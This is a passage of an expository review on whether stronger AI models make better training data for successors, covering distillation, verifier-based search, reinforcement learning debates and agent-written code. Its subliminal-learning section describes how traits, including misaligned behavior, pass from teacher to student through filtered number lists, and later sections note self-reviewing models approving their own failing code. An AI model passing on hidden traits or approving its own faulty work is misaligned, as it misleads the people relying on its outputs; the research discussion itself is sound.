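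Teachers also differ in how they write. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models as concise and R1's as more detailed. One style may be easier for a student to learn than another, regardless of the teacher's score.

In on-policy distillation too, a stronger teacher isn't always better. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two teachers for a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The teacher with lower benchmark scores produced the better student, and its predictions overlapped more with the student's at the start. The other teacher's overlap caught up later in training, but its student's results did not. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the highest-scoring of four teachers was the least useful to a student of the same size. The paper's explanation is that a teacher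 helps when its token scores separate the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. A strong teacher may give a correct solution low scores simply because the teacher would have written it differently.

The smallest students may not need an outside teacher. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the most useful feedback for a 0.6-billion-parameter model came from the same model after it had seen a correct solution. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, an 8-billion-parameter teacher gave better feedback on one of the tests.

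A stronger teacher can also make a student worse at subjects it isn't being taught. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compared teachers of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters for one 1.7-billion student. In one set of tasks, training on the 8-billion teachers' written answers recovered 99.3% of their performance in the subjects taught, but it lowered the student's score on other subjects by 14.8 points, compared with 5.4 when the teachers were small. On-policy distillation from the larger teachers recovered only 73.3%, with a drop of 3.3 points on other subjects. Testing only the subjects taught would therefore exaggerate the benefit of the stronger teacher.

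### Mistakes and hidden traits

A student that imitates its teacher closely will also imitate the teacher's mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) examined this in physics, with models that classify sprays of particles from collisions. The students picked up their own teacher's mistakes, although distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. In cases where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, however, distillation pulled the student toward the wrong answer. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) shows the same danger mathematically. A falling distillation loss guarantees that the student is getting closer to the teacher, but not that it is getting closer to the truth.

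Developers can look for mistakes in a teacher's text, but some traits pass through text that contains no visible sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves cats, for example.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
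3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student often answers "cat". Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only when the teacher and student started from the same model. This is probably because two copies of one model encode their behavior in the same parameters, so training one copy to produce numbers more like the teacher's tends to make its other behavior more like the teacher's too. Training a model with different parameters on the same numbers would not have this side effect.

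A student can also pick up traits more serious than a favorite animal in this way. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which misaligned behavior passed from teacher to student.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. With an add-on of the right size, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The effect weakened when the add-on was much smaller or larger, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also mostly disappeared if the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a chat, differed between training and testing.

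*Subliminal Steering* cites a reply by Feng (2026), who found the effect at every size of add-on after adjusting the learning rate and amount of data for each. That result undermines the argument about size but doesn't explain why the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained the whole model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found the effect in Pythia-160M, a small model with no chat training, so it isn't limited to chatbots. Longer training can strengthen the effect, but it also made that model worse at predicting text.

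The requirement that teacher and student share a starting model limits which models could pick up hidden traits. Developers often distill between versions of one model, which meets the requirement. But a new model pretrained from random parameters should pick up only the traits that are visible in the teacher's text.

### When a student passes its teacher

Gains can build up over generations only if students become stronger than their teachers. *Following the Teacher's Footsteps* (2026) gives a criterion for this. The student's gains on inputs where it does better than the teacher must exceed its losses on inputs where it does worse.

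In *Beyond the Teacher* (2026), students trained by on-policy distillation surpassed their teachers on some household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. At their best, two students each solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, while the teachers solved 16.0% and 4.7%. The students still solved over 93% of the tasks that their teachers usually solved.

In one task, the student had to heat an apple. Training raised the probability of the command "go to microwave" from about 0.0001 to 0.87, which fixed the student's mistake. It also lowered the probability of the correct command "heat apple" from 0.82 to 0.58, because the teacher gave it only 0.076. Early in training, the student corrected its mistakes faster than it lost existing skills, so stopping at the right time can produce a student that is better than its teacher.

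Busbridge and colleagues saw something similar in pretraining. Students larger than their teachers could reach a lower loss than the teachers, but only with limited distillation. With more distillation tokens, their loss rose until it matched the teacher's, because a large student can copy a weaker teacher exactly and does so with enough training. Older models can therefore help a larger successor early in training, but prolonged imitation holds it back.

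In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a student with 8 billion parameters outscored its teacher, a Qwen model with 30 billion, averaging 76.1% on six tasks to the teacher's 73.8%. With plain on-policy distillation, the same student scored about 8 points below the teacher. The teacher uses only around 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the student was at less of a disadvantage than the total parameter counts suggest.

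The teacher can even be a modified version of the student. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) used models that activate only some of their components for each token, and made each teacher by changing how many components the student model activates. Three of the four students beat their teachers in both math and code. One of them, for example, averaged 59.3 in math, compared with its teacher's 57.2. The fourth matched its teacher in math and scored slightly lower in code.

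A student can also gain from learning from several teachers, a method developers already use on large models. They train separate specialists in subjects such as math and code. The student then attempts tasks from all the subjects, and the specialist in each task's subject scores the attempt. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the leading models trained this way.

According to *MOPD* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen student closed 91% to 95% of the gap to its teacher in every subject. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash matched or exceeded the relevant teacher on most benchmarks. Because each teacher is strong in only one subject, a student can become the best model overall without beating any teacher in that teacher's subject. However, *Open-MOPD* (2026) found large differences in transfer between subjects, even when every task went to the right teacher. Subjects with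 longer answers had more influence on training because they contributed more tokens.

*MOPD* also reports that developers can repeat the process to improve both students and teachers over several rounds. This is close to the loop that forecasters have in mind. However, combining specialists mostly gathers gains the specialists have already made, so each new round needs new gains from another source.

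Further reinforcement learning can provide them, and so can correct answers from a source other than the teacher. Hinton and colleagues found that adding the true labels to a teacher's probabilities significantly improved the student. Filtering out a teacher's wrong answers should help in the same way, but Guha and colleagues tried many filters and found no significant improvement.

A simple formula separates what the student copies from what it adds:

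student's score = own level + *c* × (teacher's score − own level) + *g*

The student's own level is what it would score without a teacher, *c* is the share of the gap to the teacher that imitation closes, and *g* is what the student gains from other sources. Suppose the student's own level is 50, the teacher scores 80 and *c* is 0.9. Imitation takes the student to 77, so it passes the teacher if *g* is more than 3. If *g* is zero and *c* is at most 1, the student's score lies between its own level and the teacher's.

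The carry-over rate *r* is then *c* plus the amount *g* rises for each extra point of teacher strength. If *c* is 0.9, a teacher 10 points stronger adds 9 points through imitation, so *g* has to rise by at least 1 point for *r* to reach 1. The figures from *MOPD* suggest that *c* can be above 0.9 when teacher and student are versions of one model. The capacity gap and DeepSeek's results suggest that *c* is probably lower when the two models differ more.

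A stronger teacher could raise *g* by giving the student a better starting point for reinforcement learning, because a student that can solve more hard problems has more successes to learn from. It could also lower *g* by leaving fewer unsolved problems. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to substantially improve its distilled models but left that stage to other researchers.

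## Search and checking: how a model can produce data better than its usual answers

A model that only imitates its teacher cannot go much beyond it, so lasting progress needs another source of gains. The strongest version of the claim that gains compound from one model to the next relies on search. A model attempts each problem many times, a verifier picks out the right answers, and the next model learns to reach them in one attempt. Gwern attributed this strategy to OpenAI.

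### From Go to checkable tasks

The clearest success is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). The program started from random play and saw no human games. Before each move, it used a neural network to explore possible continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves selected by the search and the winner of the game. Each improvement in the network also improved the next search. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

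In 2022, a method called STaR applied a similar idea to language models. The model writes step-by-step solutions to questions whose answers the developer knows (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, *Escaping Collapse*, 2025). The developer discards every solution that ends in a wrong answer, fine-tunes the original model on the rest, and repeats the process. In 2023, ReST ranked and filtered solutions with a second model trained on people's preferences.

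Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks merges these steps, so that, as *Agentic Large Language Models* puts it, data generation and training form a single loop. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the existence of automatic checks is one reason the method became central to reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In GRPO, the most common algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt:

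advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts then have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

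A language model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a verifier that checks only the answer will accept it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as an important difference from Go, where every move a program makes is valid.

### The arithmetic of trying and checking

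Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The verifier accepts every right answer, but also a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then:

chance of at least one right answer in *n* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

share of accepted answers that are right = *p* / (*p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

| Success rate per try | At least one right answer in 16 tries | Tries for a 97% chance of one | Accepted answers that are right, *f* = 5% | Accepted answers that are right, *f* = 0.1% |
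|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 5 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 97% | 16 | 83% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 15% | 350 | 17% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 3,500 | 2% | 50% |

A model that solves a problem only one time in five can therefore produce data that is mostly right. If it solves the problem only one time in a hundred, most of the answers that the same verifier accepts are wrong. More attempts don't fix this, because they add accepted right and wrong answers in the same proportion. In 350 attempts, the verifier accepts on average 3.5 right answers and 17 wrong ones.

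A verifier's mistakes do the most damage on hard problems, which are also the ones a model can learn the most from. To keep 90% of the accepted answers right, the verifier can pass at most about one in 900 wrong answers when the model succeeds 1% of the time, and one in 9,000 when it succeeds 0.1% of the time. A developer could drop every problem on which few attempts pass, but would lose the hard problems. Wrong answers that pass also tend to share a pattern, such as a lucky guess on a yes-or-no question, and training on them teaches the model that habit.

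By the same arithmetic, a stronger generator that doubles the success rate on a set of hard problems from 1% to 2% raises the share solved in 16 tries from 15% to 28%. Giving the weaker model 32 tries has the same effect. With an accurate verifier, extra computing can therefore replace much of a generator's strength, which lowers the carry-over rate *r* on problems within the weaker model's reach. The stronger model is then needed only for problems that would take the weaker one too many tries to be practical. If the verifier passes 5% of wrong answers, doubling the success rate also raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 29%, which extra tries cannot do.

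### When a model checks its own answers

An answer key or a proof checker brings in information from outside the model. Many developers would like to do without one and have the model judge its own work, on the theory that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how far this works. Their main quantity, the generation-verification gap, is simple when the verifier just accepts or rejects:

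gap = accuracy of the answers the verifier keeps − accuracy of all the answers

For the imaginary verifier that passes 5% of wrong answers, the gap is 63 points when the model succeeds 20% of the time and 16 points when it succeeds 1% of the time.

Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each math problem and then judge each answer. The smallest models gained nothing from this judging, even though they got some problems right. For larger models, the gain as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with pretraining compute, at least with the more reliable ways of asking for a judgment. This supports the claim that stronger models produce better training data, since they gain more from checking their own answers.

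In experiments that varied the generator and the verifier separately, a stronger verifier increased the benefit of checking, while a stronger generator reduced it because the generator's mistakes were harder to detect. As a model improves, it therefore gains more from checking its own answers only if its judgment improves enough to keep up with those answers.

How much checking helps also depends on the task. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and using its own judgments to select answers added less than one percentage point. A model that hasn't learned a fact can't identify the correct answer either. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 9%, and its judgments added 17 points. Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing on these puzzles, although checking a finished Sudoku seems easy.

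The gains also ran out. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few tries but less likely to solve it within many, which suggests that they had stopped producing some rare correct answers.

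In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose a theory that fits this pattern. Training a model on its own output can make its existing knowledge easier to use, which they call sharpening, but it can't add information the model lacks. In their simplest version, the model scores each complete answer by the probability it assigns to that answer. The highest-scoring answer is hard to find because a model writes one token at a time. Suppose the first word is "so" with probability 0.6 and "but" with probability 0.4. If the best continuation has probability 0.4 after "so" and 0.9 after "but", the most probable answer starts with "but" (0.36 against 0.24). A model that always picks the likeliest next token would start with "so" and miss it.

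Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the one the model rated most probable. Across seven models and six tasks, the selected answers were often better than those produced by picking the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers let some of the models produce better answers without drawing many first. In their analysis, such fine-tuning works only if the original model is already reasonably likely to give good answers, although reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can relax this condition. Sharpening does improve a model, but a developer can largely exhaust the gains, so on its own it cannot keep *r* high for many generations.

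### How little outside help is enough

If self-checking runs out, the next question is how much a developer has to add from outside. Amin and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, answered it with an idea from boosting, an older technique that builds an accurate classifier out of many poor ones by concentrating each new one on the examples that the others got wrong. Each round of their procedure has four steps:

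1. The current model attempts every problem *k* times.
2. A verifier keeps a right answer wherever there is one.
3. An outside source answers the problems that are left, and at least a share β of its answers are right. Nobody has to know which ones.
4. The developer adds both sets of answers to the training data and trains the next model.

They proved that the model's error rate on these problems falls below any chosen level ε after enough rounds, with high probability. If the total weight of each round's outside answers is set to ε, the number of rounds needed is:

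rounds = (ln(2/ε) + 2) / β + 1

For an error rate of 1%, this gives 74 rounds if one in ten outside answers is right, and 731 if one in a hundred is. Each problem also needs enough attempts, about 175 in the first case for a set of 7,000 problems. The procedure works because the number of unsolved problems falls by at least a fraction β every round, and once a right answer turns up, the verifier lets the model reinforce it.

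This result is encouraging, but it assumes that the verifier never errs, that the model reproduces its training data perfectly, and that the outside source stays right on a share β of the remaining problems, even as those get harder. Amin and colleagues concede that people of fixed ability would probably not meet the last condition, but suggest that they could by correcting a better model's nearly correct answers. The theorem covers only problems in the training set, so it doesn't guarantee ability on new ones.

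The experiments tested new problems too. Amin and colleagues put a 2-billion-parameter Google model through five rounds of training on 7,000 school math problems, with these results:

| Training data | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9% |
| The model's own answers, unselected | 15.3% |
| The model's own right answers only | 37.1% |
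| Right answers plus outside answers to random problems | 42.0% |
| Right answers plus outside answers to unsolved problems | 44.6% |

Selection turned a loss of 6.6 points into a gain of 15.2, and training on the model's own checked solutions improved it as much as training on human-written ones did. No stronger model was involved. The "outside source" was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which made a fixed total of 56,000 attempts each round at the problems it received, so it made more attempts per problem as fewer remained. The new information came from the answer key. On a set of programming problems with only 374 training examples, the selective methods all scored between 31.6% and 33.4%, with no clear winner.

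### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

An accurate verifier could in principle lead a model to solutions it would never otherwise find. Researchers have debated since 2025 whether reinforcement learning does this in practice or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute by measuring pass@*k*, the share of problems a model gets right at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models, the versions before that training, on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

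For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training solve one 60% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on the first attempt would rise from 10% to 30%. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the trained model would solve only one, while the base model would almost certainly solve both.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' abilities came from their base models and did not exceed them. But a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed, so the stronger teacher did add to what the base model could do. The experiments mostly used small models and short training runs, and they left open whether larger runs would do better.

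Wen and colleagues objected that a base model with hundreds of tries can guess its way to a right answer. They counted an attempt only if an 8-billion-parameter judge model also found the reasoning correct. By that standard, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model at up to 1,024 attempts. But guessing is unlikely to fully explain the base model's right answers. Yue and colleagues had read its right answers to the hardest school math problems it solved, and found sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. They also found that the base model overtook the trained model with enough attempts in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

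Longer training was another possible answer. ProRL, a method from Nvidia, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on many kinds of problems for much longer than usual. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared its second version with the base model, giving each up to 16,384 attempts per question. The trained model solved 48 questions that the base model did not, and failed on 175 that the base model solved. Some improvements were still large. On a graph-coloring task, ProRL's first version raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, although both it and the base model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

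Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divided the gains of 20 released models into three parts: finishing an answer before the token limit, being right more often, and solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight tries. The last part contributed at most 2.1 points on each of four sets of physics and math problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, only 3.5% held up on closer examination. All 20 models had started from models that could already reason at length, so there may have been less left to add. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a single 14-billion-parameter run gained 2.1 points on the first attempt but lost 3.4 points with 64 attempts.

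The best evidence on the other side comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know exactly what the model has seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules. They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for its token limit, so it could succeed only by finding shortcuts. With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge steps. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could turn "bae" straight into "a" without first writing "bc".

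Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model as STaR does, by having it imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first, then stalled. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that didn't prevent a right answer, and imitation copies that step too. GRPO also learns from the failures, where invalid steps are more common, and so discourages them. A later model usually gets only a dataset of right answers, which contains less information than the full record of successes and failures.

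Other experiments on combining skills gave conflicting results. In one that Qu (2026) cites in *Primitives and Paths*, models first learned two functions separately, then learned through reinforcement learning to apply one after the other. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no such improvement unless the model had first seen a few two-part examples. With those examples, it progressed to problems with three to five parts. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered separate math skills mostly failed to combine them, and their scores stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

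Qu reconciles these results by arguing that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, reinforcement learning makes it do so reliably. If it has the separate skills but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them, but only once a complete attempt succeeds. If it lacks the skills, it must first acquire them another way. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly found real gains only on tasks at the edge of a model's competence.

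A stronger model can help at that edge. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first identified the problems that a model could barely solve, or just failed to solve, in 256 attempts. A teacher wrote worked solutions to about 20 of them, and the model trained on those before ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of test problems solved in 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher after three such rounds than in the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The team did not compare teachers of different strength, so the result doesn't give a value for *r*, but it shows that a few solutions to problems at the edge of a model's ability can matter more than a large volume of text.

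Making a model more reliable at skills it already has can also let it solve problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a problem needs two independent steps, and a model gets each right 1% of the time. It solves the problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 50%, it succeeds about once in four. This is the best case for compounding through search, but *OMEGA* shows that it can fail because skills that are reliable alone may not be reliable in combination. Training can also reduce the variety of a model's attempts, which rules out solutions that need unusual approaches. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) suggests that this loss is partly avoidable. Changing a few of the base model's token choices kept most of the gain from reinforcement learning, and the altered model solved more problems in 256 attempts than the fully trained one.

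### Mathematics beyond the human record

Search and checking have already produced mathematics that no human corpus contains. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

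Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program verifies step by step. The program accepts almost no invalid proofs, so *f* is close to zero, and even a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts produces clean data. A person or model still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. The remaining 55% of the manuscripts need slower checks. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error the day after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

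A model's proofs can help its successor without adding new facts about the world. A theorem follows from axioms the model already has, so a successor trained on the proof benefits from the search for it without having to repeat that search. The generator's strength should matter a great deal here, because a weaker model might not find the proof in any practical number of attempts.

The manuscripts don't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, because a base model sampled enough times might also find a result that is new to mathematics. They also don't show how much a later model would gain from training on them. If each were 20,000 tokens long, all 722 would total about 14 million tokens, roughly a millionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus. Their value would have to come from post-training, as worked examples or as hard problems with known solutions. On about nine-tenths of the problems,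 the model made no progress worth posting, so those attempts produced no successes for a later model to learn from.

### Fields without a cheap verifier

Most tasks people want AI to do have no automatic checker as reliable as Lean. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) notes that reasoning researchers mostly train and test models on tasks that can be checked automatically, and *SARL* (2026) calls verifiability a bottleneck wherever the right answer is ambiguous. Code is a middle case, because tests catch many mistakes but not all.

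Developers can instead train a reward model on people's preferences, have a model check answers against a reference, or have the model learn from expert demonstrations, as in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025). *SARL* rewards the structure of a model's reasoning and needs no correct answers. All of these methods can make a model more useful, but they are weak filters for hard problems. A judge that prefers clear, confident writing may pass far more than 5% of wrong answers. Learning from demonstrations moves the model toward what experts already do, so it resembles distillation with a human teacher.

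Using several checks helps if they make different mistakes. If two verifiers each pass 5% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of wrong answers would pass both. On a problem with a 1% success rate, adding the second verifier would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to 80%. Real checks share more of their mistakes than this. When Song and colleagues required answers to pass three of a 72-billion-parameter model's own tests instead of one, the gap grew only from about 2.5 points to 3.7.

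In experimental science, experiments check a model's proposals reliably but slowly. A model whose proposals succeed 1% of the time needs 100 tests, on average, for each success. That takes less than two minutes if each test runs for a second on a computer, but ten months if each takes a month in a laboratory that can run ten at a time. By then, the next generation of the model may already have been trained. A stronger generator therefore helps more here than in mathematics, where the developer can make up for a low success rate with many quick attempts. But where people or models have to judge the results instead, a stronger generator also makes mistakes that are harder to detect, so the data improves only if the judges get better at detecting them.

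## Code written by models and used to train later ones

Code is much quicker to check than a laboratory experiment, and models now write a great deal of it. Training data usually includes public code, so code written by one model can be used to train later ones even when nobody intended it for that purpose. A stronger model's code helps later models only if it is better to learn from and enough of the good code ends up in their training data.

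### How much new code models write

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again until it judges the task complete. Programmers keep a project in a repository and record each set of changes as a commit. On GitHub, they often group commits into a pull request, which others can review before merging it into the project.

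Agents often leave traces in these records. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for files that configure or instruct an agent, such as CLAUDE.md, for commits that name an agent as author or co-author, and for pull requests from agents' accounts. Their follow-up, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), applied the same search to 12,794 GitHub projects created after late August 2025 and found traces in 71.8% of them, compared with 26.5% of 127,670 older projects.

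The sample covers only projects with at least 10 stars (a sign of approval from users), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. A new project has to be active to reach 100 commits in a few months, and Robbes and colleagues warn that this may favor projects that use agents. A single instruction file counts as a trace, so the 72% does not measure how much code agents wrote. About 41% of the new projects with traces had an agent's mark on more than a fifth of their commits, roughly twice the proportion among older projects.

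Counting commits gives a much lower figure. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories on GitHub and other sites. With routine bots excluded, the share of activity they could attribute to AI rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. These percentages cover only the 315,426 projects with at least one commit attributed to AI, so the share across all projects was lower.

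Both studies miss code that an agent left unmarked, and the amount of such code is unknown. Users can switch off the line that names Claude Code as co-author. Other marks disappear when code is merged. Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits from OpenAI's Codex, although a separate dataset contains 814,522 Codex pull requests. They explain that projects often squash a pull request into a single commit, which erases the agent's name. A search for commits from Claude Code's own account found 28,154, and including commits with its signature in the message raised the total to 850,157.

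Commit sizes suggest that many agent-written commits are unmarked. The median commit with no sign of an agent added 10 lines in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly began writing so much more per commit, and suspect that many of these commits are agent work. Private code adds to the uncertainty. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) cites a report from Google that AI produces 75% of its new code, most of which public crawlers will never reach.

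The public code that agents write is unrepresentative of software in general. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents. The new projects are twice as likely as older projects that use agents to contain Rust, a language whose compiler gives agents detailed feedback, and less than a quarter as likely to contain Java. One developer created more repositories with agent traces during the study period than Microsoft did. A corpus built from recent public code could therefore grow quickly while covering a narrower range of work.

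### Why code should suit the loop, and what gets in the way

A compiler rejects programs with invalid syntax, and a test suite rejects those that give a wrong result on any of its examples. With checks like these, even a model that often fails can produce mostly correct training data. Programmers also fix, revert or replace published code that doesn't work, so a developer could train only on code that has lasted six months, but this would exclude the output of the newest models.

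Tests check only the behavior that somebody thought to test, and an agent may write both the program and its tests. Passing tests is also weak evidence of good design. An agent can pass every test while duplicating a function the project already has, and a programmer who later fixes a bug in one copy may miss the other.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured this kind of duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. They used a model to compare the meaning of each new function with that of every existing one, and scored each pull request by its closest match. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and people's averaged 0.153, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The method required too much computation to test more than one project, but the result suggests that agents duplicate existing code more than people do, a weakness that ordinary tests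 would not reveal.

In a wider set of 3,858 pull requests, reviewers' comments expressed less anger and disgust about agents' work than about people's. Huang and colleagues suspect that reviewers are less vigilant when code looks plausible and passes its tests.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Models are also taking over some of the reviewing, and GitHub has counted 60 million code reviews by its Copilot assistant. A reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code is likely to overlook the same mistakes.

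### Training models on their own programs

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested how much the kind of review matters. They used four open code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs in response to a fixed set of prompts, a review rule selected 5,000 of them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the selection for 3,000 steps. They compared five rules:

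| Rule | Programs kept |
|---|---|
| No review | All |
| Compile | Those that Python can compile |
| Length and repetition | Those with at least 50 tokens and little repetition |
| Perplexity | Up to a quarter of 20,000, choosing those the model found most predictable |
| Self-judging | The quarter of 20,000 that the model rated most strongly as "good" rather than "bad" |

The compile rule and the length and repetition rule are outside checks, because they stay the same however the model changes. In the last two, the model's own probabilities decide. For SantaCoder, the smallest of the four models, the percentages of programming problems solved per attempt were:

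| Benchmark and rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, no review | 17.1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| HumanEval+, compile | 17.1 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| HumanEval+, length and repetition | 17.1 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval+, perplexity | 17.1 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| HumanEval+, self-judging | 17.1 | 11.0 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
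| MBPP+, no review | 29.4 | 17.2 | 10.9 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| MBPP+, compile | 29.4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| MBPP+, length and repetition | 29.4 | 18.3 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| MBPP+, perplexity | 29.4 | 14.3 | 10.1 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| MBPP+, self-judging | 29.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 5.8 |

The other three models also ended well below their starting scores under every rule:

| Model and benchmark | Start | No review | Compile | Length and repetition | Perplexity | Self-judging |
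|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (3B), HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| StarCoder2 (3B), MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B), HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B), MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Code Llama (7B), HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| Code Llama (7B), MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

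The Qwen model started highest and lost the most. Without review, its score on HumanEval+ went from 37.2% to 26.2%, 12.8%, 11.6%, 12.8% and finally 4.3%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, it fell from 23.8% to zero.

Self-judging became a poor filter as training went on. The models gave their own programs higher approval scores while their benchmark results got worse. By the fifth round, only 32.0% of the programs the Qwen model had approved passed a basic execution check, compared with 33.4% in the run with no review and 89.8% with the compile rule.

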